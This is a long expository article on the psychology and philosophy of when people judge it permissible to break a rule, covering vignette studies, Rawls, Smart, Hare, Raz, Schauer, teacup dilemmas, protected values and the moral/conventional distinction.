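# When People Judge It Permissible to Break a Rule

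## What it means to break a rule and to judge it permissible

Psychologists who study permissible rule-breaking want to explain why people accept some violations of a rule and condemn others, often in cases they have never met before. In a standard example, five people are waiting in line at a deli to order sandwiches from the only cashier. A customer who is already eating his soup drops his spoon, walks up to the counter and asks for another one. Then someone comes in from the street, walks past the line and asks for a sandwich. Both skip the line, but most readers will probably feel that only the first request is acceptable, although nobody taught them a rule about spoons. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) built an experiment on such cases in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* They describe the work as descriptive ethics, meaning that it studies what people think is right or wrong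 and leaves open whether they are correct.

In this literature, a rule is a general directive, written or unwritten, that requires, forbids or permits a class of actions, such as "no cutting in line" at the deli. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022) add in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition* that people can usually state such a directive in a few words, such as "don't lie" or "don't steal". Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether a rule has any force beyond the good that following it usually does, and this definition leaves that dispute open.

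The letter of a rule is what its wording literally covers. Its purpose, or spirit, is the goal people understand it to serve. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* (Garcia, Chen and Gordon, 2014) defines the spirit as the law's "perceived intention", so two people who agree about the wording can still disagree about what the rule is for. Kwon and colleagues take the purpose of a waiting line to be treating each person's claim as equal, but grant that order and predictability may also be part of it.

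An act that breaks the letter of a rule usually also defeats its purpose. *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models* (Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2024) uses cases where an act does only one of the two. In one example, Mary wants to keep her house clean and announces that no one may wear shoes inside. A guest in new sneakers breaks the letter of the rule but leaves the floor spotless. A barefoot guest with a bleeding toe follows the letter but defeats the purpose by staining the carpets.

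An exception is a case that a rule's wording covers but in which people judge it acceptable to break the rule. The clean sneakers may be one. A firefighter who runs into Mary's burning house in muddy boots is surely another, even though he dirties the floor. So an exception can go against the rule's purpose when something else matters more.

*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) uses an office example to explain why we have rules with exceptions instead of simply better rules. An instruction to buy the expensive printer paper with faster shipping if the client demands print-outs by Tuesday is easy to follow, but it applies only once and is useless when the office runs short of something else. "Maximize profits" always applies, but it is almost no help in deciding which paper to buy. Workable rules fall somewhere in between. They are general enough to use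 again and specific enough to act on, but they will sometimes give the wrong answer in a case their makers did not foresee.

The customer who skips the line for a spoon may not be breaking a rule. He broke it, and people forgive the breach, if the rule is "everyone who wants something from the cashier waits their turn", but not if it is "everyone who wants to buy something waits their turn". Awad and colleagues faced this problem when they recorded whether the person in each scenario wanted the line's main service. They took the deli's main service to be selling items, but concede that someone else could draw the boundary differently. Because the rule is unwritten, people who answer "yes, that's OK" may be allowing an exception to it, or they may think it doesn't apply.

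### Four questions about one act

People can ask four separate questions about an act: whether it broke a rule, whether it was acceptable, whether the person is to blame, and whether anyone should punish them. In conversation people move from one question to the next, but the answers can differ for the same act.

A violation judgment is about whether an act broke a rule, while a permissibility judgment is about whether the act was morally acceptable, whether or not it broke the rule. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give an example that separates them. A company requires its employees to hand in a weekly progress report by 5pm on Friday. One Friday afternoon an employee's spouse goes into labor, the employee rushes to the hospital, and the report comes in late. The employee has broken the rule, but hardly anyone would say that staying to finish the report was the right thing to do. If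 instead no one were in labor and the supervisor had already complained that this employee gets too little done, the violation would be the same, but the permissibility judgment would likely change.

Blame concerns the person more than the act, and it depends on what the person knew, intended and could control. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw (2015) describe Doreen, who is driving home in a car her mechanic has just serviced. The speed limit is 55 miles per hour and she means to obey it, but her speedometer is faulty and reads 55 when she is doing 60. Turri and Blouw ask whether Doreen should be criticized for driving at that speed, and separately whether there is a sense in which it is incorrect for her to do so. In another version they simply ask whether she broke the rules. She did, but it is hard to see what anyone could blame her for.

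Punishment is a further step because it is something people do in response, and it has its own reasons, such as deterrence or treating like cases alike. Punishment and blame can each occur without the other. A police officer with a radar gun might fine Doreen without thinking any worse of her, and someone mildly annoyed at a pedestrian for crossing against the light may still think a fine absurd. Not every philosopher would accept this separation. Turri and Blouw open their paper with a line from John Stuart Mill, who held that calling something wrong implies that the person ought to be punished for it in some way. Even on Mill's view, though, a person can break a rule without doing wrong, so whether someone broke a rule is still a separate question from whether they did wrong or deserve blame or punishment.

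Two studies can seem to contradict each other because the researchers asked different questions. For example, a participant can say that the guest in clean sneakers broke Mary's rule without saying that the guest did anything bad.

### Exceptions and excuses

Doreen and the employee at the hospital both broke a rule, and most people would let both of them off, but for different reasons. The employee did the right thing. Doreen should not have driven so fast, but she has an excuse.

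The classic version of this distinction comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin (1956), who imagines someone defending having dropped a tea-tray. The person might say that an emotional storm was about to break out, so dropping the tray was a good idea. Someone who says this accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, which philosophers call a justification. If the person mentions a wasp instead, they are offering an excuse, because they admit that the act was bad but deny full responsibility for it. An exception to a rule, in the sense defined above, is a justified departure from it. Kelly (2013), in *What Is an Excuse?*, explains the underlying point by separating the judgment that an act is wrong from the judgment that the agent is to blame for it. An excuse is available when the act is wrong but the agent is not to blame.

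The deli customer dropped the spoon by accident, which excuses dropping it, but he went up to the counter on purpose, so he needs a justification for that.

It can be hard to say whether someone who broke a rule did the right thing or did the wrong thing for a forgivable reason. Suppose a customer pushes to the front of a line to get sugar for a stranger who seems to be having a diabetic emergency, but the stranger is only tired. Marcia Baron's *Justifications and Excuses* (2004) traces part of the disagreement over such reasonable mistakes to what "justified" describes. If it describes the action, the customer has only an excuse, because the stranger didn't need the sugar. If it describes the person, as Baron prefers, the customer was justified in acting as he did. Experimenters who want to study exceptions do better to leave mistakes and accidents out of the story, because people may answer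 yes to "Was it OK?" whether they think the customer was justified or only excused.

### Rules, outcomes, agreement

Explanations of how people reach these judgments fall into three families, each with a counterpart in moral philosophy.

Rule-based accounts hold that people have general rules in mind and judge an act by checking whether it falls under one. An exception then requires another rule, or a clause in the existing one, such as "customers who have already ordered may come back to the counter". The corresponding view in philosophy is deontology, which judges actions by duties and prohibitions.

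On outcome-based accounts, people judge an act by its benefits and harms for those affected. Getting the new spoon delays the people in line by a few seconds and lets a man eat his lunch. Philosophers call the corresponding theory consequentialism.

On agreement-based accounts, people judge an act by whether those affected would accept it. The person judging can imagine their response without asking them, such as what the five people in line would say to a man who has a bowl of soup but no spoon. The corresponding philosophical theory is contractualism, which psychologists studied much less than the other two until recently.

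People tend to agree to things that benefit them, so outcomes and agreement are easy to confuse. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) separates them with an example. Two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. The total benefit is greatest, at $20, if the second person takes all ten, but then the first person gets nothing and has no reason to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard answer from bargaining theory, chooses the division that maximizes the product of the two gains. If the first person receives *n* tokens, the gains are *n* and 2(10 − *n*) dollars, and their product, 2*n*(10 − *n*), is largest at *n* = 5. Each person therefore takes five tokens. The total drops to $15, but both are better off than with no deal.

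At the deli, too, adding up benefits and harms can give a different answer from asking what people would agree to. Suppose the man who wants a sandwich is in such a hurry that he would gain more by skipping the line than the five people in it would lose together. Adding up benefits and harms favors letting him through, but the five might well refuse because they would gain nothing. They would be more likely to let someone skip the line to get a new spoon, if only because any of them could drop a spoon tomorrow.

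All three families of theories predict the same judgment about the spoon, so it is a poor test of them. Researchers need cases where the predictions differ, which is one reason the scenarios in later studies are so strange. The theories can also be compatible. A person might usually judge by a rule and think about outcomes or agreement only when the rule seems to give the wrong answer. Levine, Chater and colleagues go further and treat both rules and the weighing of outcomes as shortcuts to working out what people would agree on.

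### How a vignette study works

Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, short written scenarios that participants judge. The researcher writes several versions of a story that differ in only one detail, such as the reason for going to the front of the line. Participants read one or more versions and answer a question, often with just yes or no. If the answers differ between versions, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the researcher attributes the difference to that detail.

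Much depends on the details of how these studies were run. In the study with criticism questions, Turri and Blouw also asked participants what the speed limit was and how fast Doreen was actually going, and excluded those who got such facts wrong. Awad and colleagues hid an instruction in a question about education, telling participants to tick none of the boxes and type a set phrase instead; after such checks they kept 301 of 407 people. They also had half the participants judge the acts before rating the harms and benefits, and the other half afterwards, in case thinking about harm first changed their judgments. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose fantastical stories so that participants could not rely on remembering what they had thought about a similar case.

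A vignette records what people say about an imagined act, which may differ from what they would do, or from what they would say if they were waiting in line for their own lunch. A yes also doesn't show why a participant finds the act permissible. One participant may accept the request for a spoon because the man had already waited once, another because it takes five seconds.

When each participant gives only one yes-or-no answer about a case, no analysis of the answers can show whether individuals were certain or torn. Suppose that 60% say yes. Six in ten participants may have been certain that the act was fine and the other four certain that it was not. The same figure would appear if every participant were torn and had a 60% chance of saying yes. The figure therefore doesn't establish that people find the act "60% acceptable", in the sense that each of them is slightly in favor.

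Smooth averages can mislead in the same way, because a group's approval can decline gradually even when each member applies a strict cutoff. If ten people will tolerate delays of up to 10, 20, 30 seconds and so on up to 100 from someone who cuts in, seven of them will accept a delay of 35 seconds and four will accept 65. Awad and colleagues take graded answers as a first hint that their participants are not applying a simple rule. Such answers are good evidence that participants do not all apply the same simple rule, but they do not exclude the possibility that each participant applies a different one.

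Collecting many judgments from each participant helps. Engelmann and colleagues gathered 96 from each person in their first experiments, and Kwon and colleagues checked whether any individual had given the same verdict every time. Another option is to drop the yes-or-no format. In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, participants saw two objects at a time and, in one condition, picked the worse violation of a sign reading "no vehicles in the park". This method produces a ranking and shows in more detail how far people agree.

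Most participants in this research are English speakers who fill in online surveys for small payments, on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Turri and Blouw admitted only residents of the United States, and 97% of the participants in their first experiment listed English as their native language. Engelmann and colleagues required participants to be native English speakers. Exceptions include Turri's later study of Korean and American adults, *Excuse Validation: A Cross-cultural Study*. Customs about waiting in line, promises and property differ between societies, and people's readiness to bend them may differ too. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore limit part of their claim to their participants' culture, where they say it is socially acceptable to settle a moral question by imagining what the people involved would agree to.

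## Summaries or binding constraints, from the 1950s

On the summary view, a rule summarizes past judgments about which acts turn out best and has no force beyond them. If the rule against cutting in line is like this, a customer who knows that cutting in would do more good this time has no reason to wait. On the constraint view, a rule gives people a reason to comply even when breaking it would turn out better. That reason doesn't have to be decisive, so someone can hold the constraint view and still think that the employee whose spouse went into labor was right to leave the report unfinished.

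### Rawls on punishment and promises

The philosopher John Rawls named the summary view, and he thought it was badly wrong about at least two rules. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) defended utilitarianism, the theory that the right act or institution is the one that does the most good overall. Critics had objected that a utilitarian must approve of hanging an innocent man if that would deter enough crime, and must break a promise whenever breaking it would do slightly more good.

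Rawls replied that these critics confuse justifying a practice with justifying an act that falls under it. A practice, in his sense, is an activity structured by rules about roles, moves and penalties, such as a game, a trial or a parliament. He imagines a boy asking his father why J went to jail yesterday, and the father answering that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father talks about protecting good people from bad ones. Rawls thinks utilitarian arguments belong to the legislator, who looks ahead to what the penal system will do for society, rather than to the judge, who looks back at what the accused did.

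Rawls invents an institution called "telishment" to test whether a utilitarian legislator would let officials frame the innocent. Under telishment, senior officials may stage the trial of an innocent man if they think a crime wave calls for it. Nobody could check how the officials used this power, and citizens would not know whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be next. These problems make the institution much harder to defend than a single secret hanging, which can look useful in a philosopher's example.

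Promises raise the opposite worry, that a utilitarian cannot explain why they bind. One defense was that every broken promise weakens trust in promising, so breaking one is hardly ever best on the whole. The philosopher W. D. Ross had objected that some promises are known only to the two people involved. In Rawls's version, a son makes a promise to his dying father about the estate. If the son breaks it, nobody's trust is weakened, yet the promise seems as binding as any other. Rawls answers that the son may not decide the case on its merits, because the point of promising is to give up that freedom so that people can make plans. The son can use any excuse the practice allows, possibly including that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences, but he can't defend himself by saying only that breaking it was best on the whole. Rawls doubts that someone who said this would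 know what "I promise" means.

Rawls traced the critics' mistake to the summary conception of rules. On this conception, people first decide particular cases by asking what would do the most good, and when similar cases keep coming up, they record the answer as a rule to save time. His example is a maxim not to tell fatally ill people what is wrong with them. Such people would ask what is wrong with them whether or not anyone had the maxim, and anyone may reconsider it in a particular case. The maxim is worth adopting if it usually gives the right answer, or if people would make more mistakes by deciding for themselves. On this conception, perfectly rational utilitarians who never made mistakes would have no rules.

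On the practice conception, the rules come before the actions they define. Running across a field and sliding into a bag counts as stealing a base only in a game of baseball. If a batter asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole, the other players will think he is joking. Rawls adds that a particular case cannot be an exception to the rule of a practice, and that what looks like an exception is a further specification of the rule. If waiting in line is a practice, the customer who skips the line to get a new spoon hasn't broken its rule, and anyone who thinks he has doesn't know the full rule.

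The practice conception differs from the constraint view. The rules of a practice define acts that would not exist without it, whereas a moral constraint usually forbids something people could do anyway, such as hitting a stranger. The rules of baseball determine what a strikeout is, but they give nobody a reason to play baseball, and Rawls says a person can accept his argument and still be as radical as they like about their society's practices. He also believed that practices define relatively few acts in moral life, and that his conception fits law better than most moral argument. Someone could therefore accept what he says about promises and still hold the summary view of a rule like "don't hit people".

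### Is it irrational to follow a rule that gives the wrong answer?

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, J. J. C. Smart (1956) defended the summary view. Suppose that following a certain rule gives the best possible result in 99% of cases. Smart agrees that people should follow it when they are in a hurry or can't trust themselves to be impartial. But if someone has worked out the consequences, has perfect faith in the calculation, and knows that breaking the rule in this case will prevent some avoidable misery, Smart calls obeying it anyway "superstitious rule-worship". He compares such a person to a sailor with an almanac that gives the ship's position correctly 99% of the time. It makes sense for the sailor to use the almanac when there is no time for the long calculation or when an arithmetic mistake is likely, but not to do the calculation, be sure of it, and still steer by the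 almanac.

Smart applies this to a secret promise. A friend dying on a desert island makes him promise to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club, but after his rescue Smart sees that a hospital would do more good with it. He concludes that he ought to give the hospital the money. He admits that in practice he would probably keep the promise out of habit. He also grants that if he broke it and other people found out, they would be right to condemn him, because condemning promise-breakers is useful even when they did the best thing.

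Smart was writing about how people ought to think. He says the view he attacks may well describe how the "unreflective twentieth century Englishman" thinks about morality. A survey showing that people respect rules for their own sake would therefore not refute him, although it would refute a psychologist who claimed that the summary view describes ordinary judgment.

R. M. Hare was also a utilitarian, but he thought that calling moral rules "rules of thumb" was thoroughly misleading, because an engineer who departs from a rule of thumb feels no guilt. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978) describes him smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his baggage. When a guard asks what is in the trunk, Hare lies. He is certain that he ought to lie, but he still feels guilty, and he thinks he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

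Hare explains the guilt by dividing moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people rely on fairly simple principles that their upbringing has built into their character, with strong feelings attached. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected, and use this to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. When someone rightly overrides a principle that was sound to acquire, the feelings attached to it remain, so they feel guilty. An "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias would need only critical thinking, while a "prole", who cannot think critically at all, would have to get his principles from other people. Everyone else is a mixture of the two, and how far they should trust their own critical thinking depends on how good they are at it.

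Joseph Raz moved further from the summary view. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he proposed that a mandatory rule gives people an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. If the rule about the employee's weekly progress report only added weight in favor of finishing on time, enough small inconveniences would outweigh it. On Raz's account, the employee should not act on such inconveniences at all, however many there are. The rule excludes only some reasons, though, and presumably not a spouse going into labor.

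In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) asked what must be true for a rule to exist. For Schauer, a rule is a generalization with a justification behind it, and the two rarely match perfectly. For example, the law sets a minimum driving age of sixteen because only responsible people should drive. This rule is over-inclusive because it keeps responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless adults drive. Likewise, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear.

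When a generalization conflicts with its justification, someone may follow the justification and admit the guide dog. The generalization is then "transparent", and Schauer calls it a rule of thumb. If they instead treat the wording itself as a reason to keep the dog out, the generalization is "entrenched", and only then is it a rule in his sense. Entrenchment comes in degrees. Following the purpose is also different from doing what is best all things considered. It would let the guest in clean sneakers into Mary's house but keep the firefighter out, even though letting the firefighter in would be best.

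Schauer also describes rule-sensitive particularism, in which people decide every case on its merits but count the value of having a rule as one of those merits. Such people are hard to distinguish from those who give a rule some weight of its own, because both accept small losses to follow the rule and break it when the stakes are high. An experimenter who sees only their judgments may be unable to tell them apart.

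### A worked comparison

Invented numbers can illustrate Rawls's remark that people may make more mistakes by judging for themselves. Suppose a rule covers 100 cases, and in 5 of them it would be better to break it. Someone who follows the rule blindly makes 5 mistakes. Someone who judges each case separately spots 4 of the 5 exceptions, but also breaks the rule in 10 of the 95 cases where they should have followed it. That person makes 11 mistakes, 1 by missing an exception and 10 by wrongly breaking the rule.

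The person judging case by case is right 89 times out of 100 and could reasonably feel competent. But they are wrong in 10 of the 14 cases they judge to be exceptions. Real exceptions are so rare that even a fairly low rate of false alarms outnumbers them.

So far every mistake has counted the same. Let *M* be the harm from missing a real exception and *W* the harm from a wrongful breach. Blind following causes 5*M* of harm, and judging case by case causes *M* + 10*W*. Blind following is therefore better when 5*M* < *M* + 10*W*, or *M* < 2.5*W*. If missing an exception means that somebody waits a little longer for a sandwich, blind following is probably better. If it means that someone in a medical emergency gets no help, judging case by case is better, even with the additional wrongful breaches.

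People can also keep to the rule except where it looks badly wrong. Suppose that someone who does this catches only 3 of the 5 exceptions but wrongly breaks the rule just once. The cost is 2*M* + *W*. With the cost of a wrongful breach set at 1, the totals are:

| Cost of missing an exception | Always follow the rule | Judge every case | Break it only in glaring cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 1 | 10.2 | 1.4 |
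| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 | 100 | 30 | 41 |

Hare makes a similar argument about seat belts. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational to wear one, even though someone can describe a crash in which the belt kills the driver. He adds that assessing a moral principle requires weighing how bad the unusual cases are against how often they actually occur.

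None of this answers Smart's objection. The calculation explains why people who can't reliably recognize exceptions should stick to the rule, but it doesn't explain why someone who knows that the present case is one of the five exceptions should do so. The summary view and the constraint view disagree only about what that person should do.

### What the views predict

An experimenter can put participants in roughly that position by telling them exactly what will happen. In the jockey club case, the experimenter could guarantee that nobody will ever learn of the promise. If people treat rules as summaries, they should find it permissible to give the money to the hospital, because the promise should make no difference once they know the outcome. More generally, they should judge two acts with the same results alike, even if only one breaks a rule. If people treat rules as constraints, they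 should judge the rule-breaking act more harshly, although a large enough benefit may still persuade them to allow it.

The other accounts make more specific predictions. Rawls's account of promises implies that people will reject "it was best on the whole" as a defense for breaking one but accept recognized excuses, such as a serious emergency. Hare's implies that people will approve of some breaches but still expect the rule-breaker to feel bad about them, and that they will rely on rules more when they have little time or information. Raz's implies that some benefits will not affect people's judgments, however large those benefits are. Schauer's implies that judgments will depend partly on whether the rule's wording covers the case, even when everyone agrees about the rule's purpose.

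### Teacups

Psychologists first came to this question while studying a different problem. Most people think it permissible to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a stranger in front of a train to save five, even though the number of deaths is the same. One popular explanation was that pushing someone is emotionally upsetting in a way that diverting a train is not. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, suspected that rules also contributed to these judgments, and wrote versions of the dilemmas in which very little was at stake.

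In these versions, a mother tells her child not to break any of the teacups. In one story, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and the child diverts it onto a track where it smashes one. In the other, a toy truck is about to crush five cups, and the child stops it by throwing a sixth, which breaks. Although few readers will be upset about a teacup, Nichols and Mallon found an asymmetry similar to the one in the original dilemmas across two experiments.

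The summary view has trouble explaining this. If "don't break the cups" is just advice for keeping as many cups as possible, both children followed its spirit equally well, since each lost one cup to save five. A defender of a rule-based account can say that throwing a cup is a clearer case of breaking a cup, but must still explain why people read the rule that way, since the child who diverts the train also knowingly causes a cup to break. A mother's order is also an odd example of a summary, because the child may owe her obedience regardless of what the family has learned from past experience with teacups.

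In a third experiment, Nichols and Mallon found that people distinguish between whether an act violates a moral rule (a violation judgment) and whether it is wrong all things considered (a permissibility judgment). This is good evidence that people do more than check an act against a list of prohibitions. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between the summary view and the constraint view, since both allow that it can be right to break a rule. Nichols and Mallon concluded that people judge whether an act is wrong, all things considered, by drawing on rules, emotional responses and an assessment of the act's good and bad consequences.

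### Values people refuse to trade

Some people say that certain things should not be done whatever the benefit. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied such refusals in *Protected Values* (1997). They defined a protected value as one that a person will not trade off against other values, especially money. One of their examples was destroying natural forests and driving species extinct. They proposed that people refuse because they follow a rule about what they may take part in, not because they value forests very highly.

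The difference shows up when quantity varies. Someone who values forests highly should still think it worse to destroy ten than to destroy one, and should agree to lose a small forest to save a large one. Someone with a rule against destroying forests may find both acts equally forbidden, and may refuse to destroy the small forest even if somebody else will then destroy the large one. Baron and Spranca found that people who refused a trade-off also tended to be insensitive to quantity and to care about their own participation as well as the result. This is hard to reconcile with a pure summary view, because a person who is only estimating which act turns out best has to care how much good or harm each act does.

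Baron and Sarah Leshner found in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) that people often gave up these refusals when the harm was very small or unlikely, or once they had thought about counterexamples. People may sometimes say "never" to stress how much something matters. This weakens the case for absolute prohibitions more than the case for the constraint view, since a constraint can allow exceptions and still be a constraint.

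The way researchers present the choice also matters. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, asked people about policies that would knowingly damage a resource to prevent greater damage, and about policies that would allow the greater damage to happen. When participants judged one decision on its own, those who endorsed moral rules differed from those who didn't in how much they approved of doing the harm. When they saw both options side by side, their approval depended on the total harm, regardless of whether the policy did the harm or allowed it.

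A defender of the summary view can cite this result as support, since people rely on a rule when it is hard to tell how good an option is and drop it once they can compare the outcomes directly. Hare might say that the comparison prompts critical thinking. But placing two totals side by side may also suggest to participants that they are supposed to judge the totals. Bartels concluded more modestly that moral judgment depends heavily on context.

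### Rules that save thinking

Recent psychologists have revived part of the summary view in terms of limited mental resources. Levine and colleagues, whose paper includes the printer-paper example, grant that rules also help people act consistently, coordinate with each other and catch free-riders, but they concentrate on how rules save people thinking. Working out the ideal decision takes time and information, so for routine matters it is sensible to rely on a rule that usually gives a good answer. A good rule forbids as many harmful acts as possible and few harmless ones, and it also has to be easy to write down, remember and use.

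If that is what rules are for, breaking one can be rational. Levine and colleagues say that a person may do so when the rule clearly leads to a result unacceptably far from the ideal one. The word "clearly" limits this to cases like those in the last column of the table. A person who checked every case for small improvements would lose the savings that justified the rule and would also raise many false alarms.

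For Smart, who held the classic summary view, a rule is supposed to approximate the act with the best consequences. Levine and colleagues think a rule can instead be meant to approximate what the people affected would agree to.

Mallon and Nichols argue in *Dual processes and moral rules* that reasoning from a rule one can consciously state need not be demanding. It takes little effort to think "that's stealing, so it's wrong". They are responding to the many psychologists who assume that conscious reasoning is slow and effortful, and infer that most everyday moral judgment must be automatic and emotional. If Mallon and Nichols are right, rules can save effort even when people apply them consciously. This would not settle whether a rule has any force once a person has thought the case through.

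### How defenders of the summary view reply

The hardest results to explain on a pure summary view are those where people object to a breach even though the outcomes are equal or favor it. The teacups and the indifference to quantity are two examples. In a third, from *When it is not out of line to get out of line* by Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, participants condemned someone for leaving a line even though this made the group better off overall.

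One reply is that participants don't believe the vignette. In real life nobody can guarantee that a promise will stay secret or that a thrown cup will stop a truck, and people who have learned to distrust such guarantees may also distrust them in an experiment. This is a fair worry about any one story, but it would explain the teacup results only if people doubted the thrown cup more than the diverted train. That is possible, and researchers can check by asking participants how likely they think each outcome is.

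Smart's distinction between the value of an act and the value of praising it allows another reply. A participant who answers "not OK" may be refusing to encourage acts of that kind, while accepting that this one did some good. This reply fits promises and waiting in line, where one person's breach can tempt others. It fits the teacups less well, unless it is worse to encourage a child to throw cups than to divert toy trains into them, as parents may well think.

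Baron had suggested a different explanation in *Nonconsequentialist Decisions* (1994). People learn rules that produce good results in ordinary cases, and then apply them in cases where they don't. For example, a rule against harming people directly is excellent advice nearly all the time, and someone who has absorbed it may keep applying it when the harm would prevent something worse. This explanation accounts for most of the awkward results, but it implies that people give a rule weight even where following it does no good, as the constraint view holds. The summary view could still be right about where rules come from, and Smart could still be right that people who stick to them in such cases are making a mistake.

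## Rules that no authority can lift, from the 1970s

In the teacup stories, the child's mother made the rule and could have withdrawn it. Few people would have thought it wrong for the child to smash the cups if she had said to, but most would probably still have objected if she had told the child to hit a playmate. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied which rules an authority can lift, at first mainly by asking children.

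The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget would not have expected young children to see a difference. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Moral Judgment*, his 1932 book *The Moral Judgment of the Child* argued that children begin by rigidly accepting what authorities dictate, and only later realize that people make rules in dealing with each other and can therefore change them. Lawrence Kohlberg, who built on Piaget's work, thought that children up to about six call an act wrong because they expect someone to punish it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. On either account, a young child has only one idea of a rule, which covers both hitting and chewing gum in class. The child should therefore accept a teacher's permission to hit as readily as permission to chew gum.

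### The interview

Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel suspected this was wrong. He and his colleagues, known as social domain theorists, hold that children understand moral rules and conventional rules separately from an early age. In their view, moral rules concern harm, justice and rights, while conventional rules help a group coordinate and could easily have been different.

To test this, Turiel based an interview on two ideas from moral philosophy: that a moral requirement doesn't depend on what an institution allows, and that it applies to everyone in similar circumstances. The interviewer describes an act, such as one child hitting another or a child chewing gum in class, and asks whether it is wrong. Children usually say both are wrong. The interviewer may then ask how serious each act is, and children tend to rate hitting as worse.

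The interviewer then asks whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it. Most children say that hitting would still be wrong but chewing gum would be fine. A rule has authority independence if people judge breaking it to be wrong even when an authority permits it. The interviewer also asks whether the act would be wrong in another school or country, and children usually condemn hitting there but not chewing gum. Finally, the interviewer asks why the act is wrong. Children mention the pain that hitting causes, but for chewing gum they mention the rule, the teacher or a likely punishment.

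Social domain theorists classify a judgment as moral if the child says the act is wrong, would still be wrong with permission, and would be wrong elsewhere too. They don't use how much punishment the child thinks the act deserves, because people also punish breaches of convention.

An early test used events that children had seen. In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1978) observed breaches of rules in ten preschools, classified each as moral or conventional, and interviewed children aged three to five who had witnessed them. The children's view of an event matched the researchers' classification in 83% of cases, whereas random answers would have matched about half the time. Nucci and Turiel (1976) had already reported 98 breaches from the first four schools in a conference paper, *Social Interactions and the Development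 of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*.

Many later studies found the same pattern, and most children showed it by their fourth birthday. This is strong evidence that children start to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones earlier than Piaget and Kohlberg thought, though there may be a still earlier stage when they don't. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* followed 93 children who watched puppets harm someone, destroy property or sort objects incorrectly. At two and a half, children's judgments of the moral and conventional breaches were closely related (a correlation of .78), so a child who condemned one kind usually condemned the other. A year later the correlation had fallen to .30.

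Turiel thinks that children can work out for themselves that hitting is wrong. A child who sees someone push another child off a swing remembers being hurt herself, compares what happened with what would have happened without the push, and concludes that people shouldn't do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "it would be better if nobody got hurt" doesn't imply that people ought not to push, and that Turiel doesn't explain how the child gets from one to the other.

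### What permission can do

If the distinction holds, permission should create exceptions to some rules but not others. When a teacher says the class may chew gum today, she suspends the rule against it, and a pupil who chews gum has nothing to justify. If she says the class may hit each other today, hitting will still hurt, so the pupils still have a reason not to do it.

A rule that no authority can lift can still have exceptions. If a child pushed a classmate out of the way of a bicycle, most people would call that a justified exception, whatever the teacher had said about pushing. The interview tests only whether an authority's permission can make an act acceptable, not whether permission from the person affected can. A teacher can't make it acceptable for one child to keep another's toy, but the toy's owner can, as agreement-based accounts would predict.

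Authority independence also doesn't show that people treat a rule as a constraint. Someone who thinks "don't hit" merely summarizes what usually happens when people hit each other will also say that the teacher's permission changes nothing, because it doesn't make hitting hurt less.

Authorities can't change conventional rules however they like. A head teacher may let pupils come to school in pajamas, but probably not on a freezing day when they will be outside for hours. She may let them call her by her first name, but not call a classmate by a humiliating nickname. Conventional rules about clothes and names also affect people's comfort and dignity, which limits what she can permit. It may therefore be a mistake to sort whole rules into those an authority can change and those it can't, because the same rule can be open to some changes but not others.

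### Offensive acts that harm nobody

Richard Shweder and colleagues (1987) made the first major challenge to Turiel's claim that people treat a rule as moral only if breaking it involves harm, injustice or a violation of rights. They questioned orthodox Hindus living around a temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and Americans living near the University of Chicago. Both groups treated kicking a sleeping dog as a moral wrong. Only the Indians condemned an eldest son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died. They treated this as a moral wrong too, although it seems to harm nobody.

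Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the Indian participants did see a victim, because they believed that the father's soul would not receive salvation if his son ate chicken. If so, the two groups agreed that harming others is wrong but disagreed about what harms them.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt therefore looked for acts that were offensive but harmless, and asked participants whether anyone was hurt. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), which he wrote with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, described a family who eat their dog after a car has killed it, and a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. They compared people in Philadelphia with people in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and the poorer, less westernized Recife. By their measure, people in Recife were the most likely to treat such acts as moral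 wrongs, and people in Philadelphia the least. But social class mattered much more than city, and in all three places poorer participants were more likely than richer ones to treat the acts as moral wrongs.

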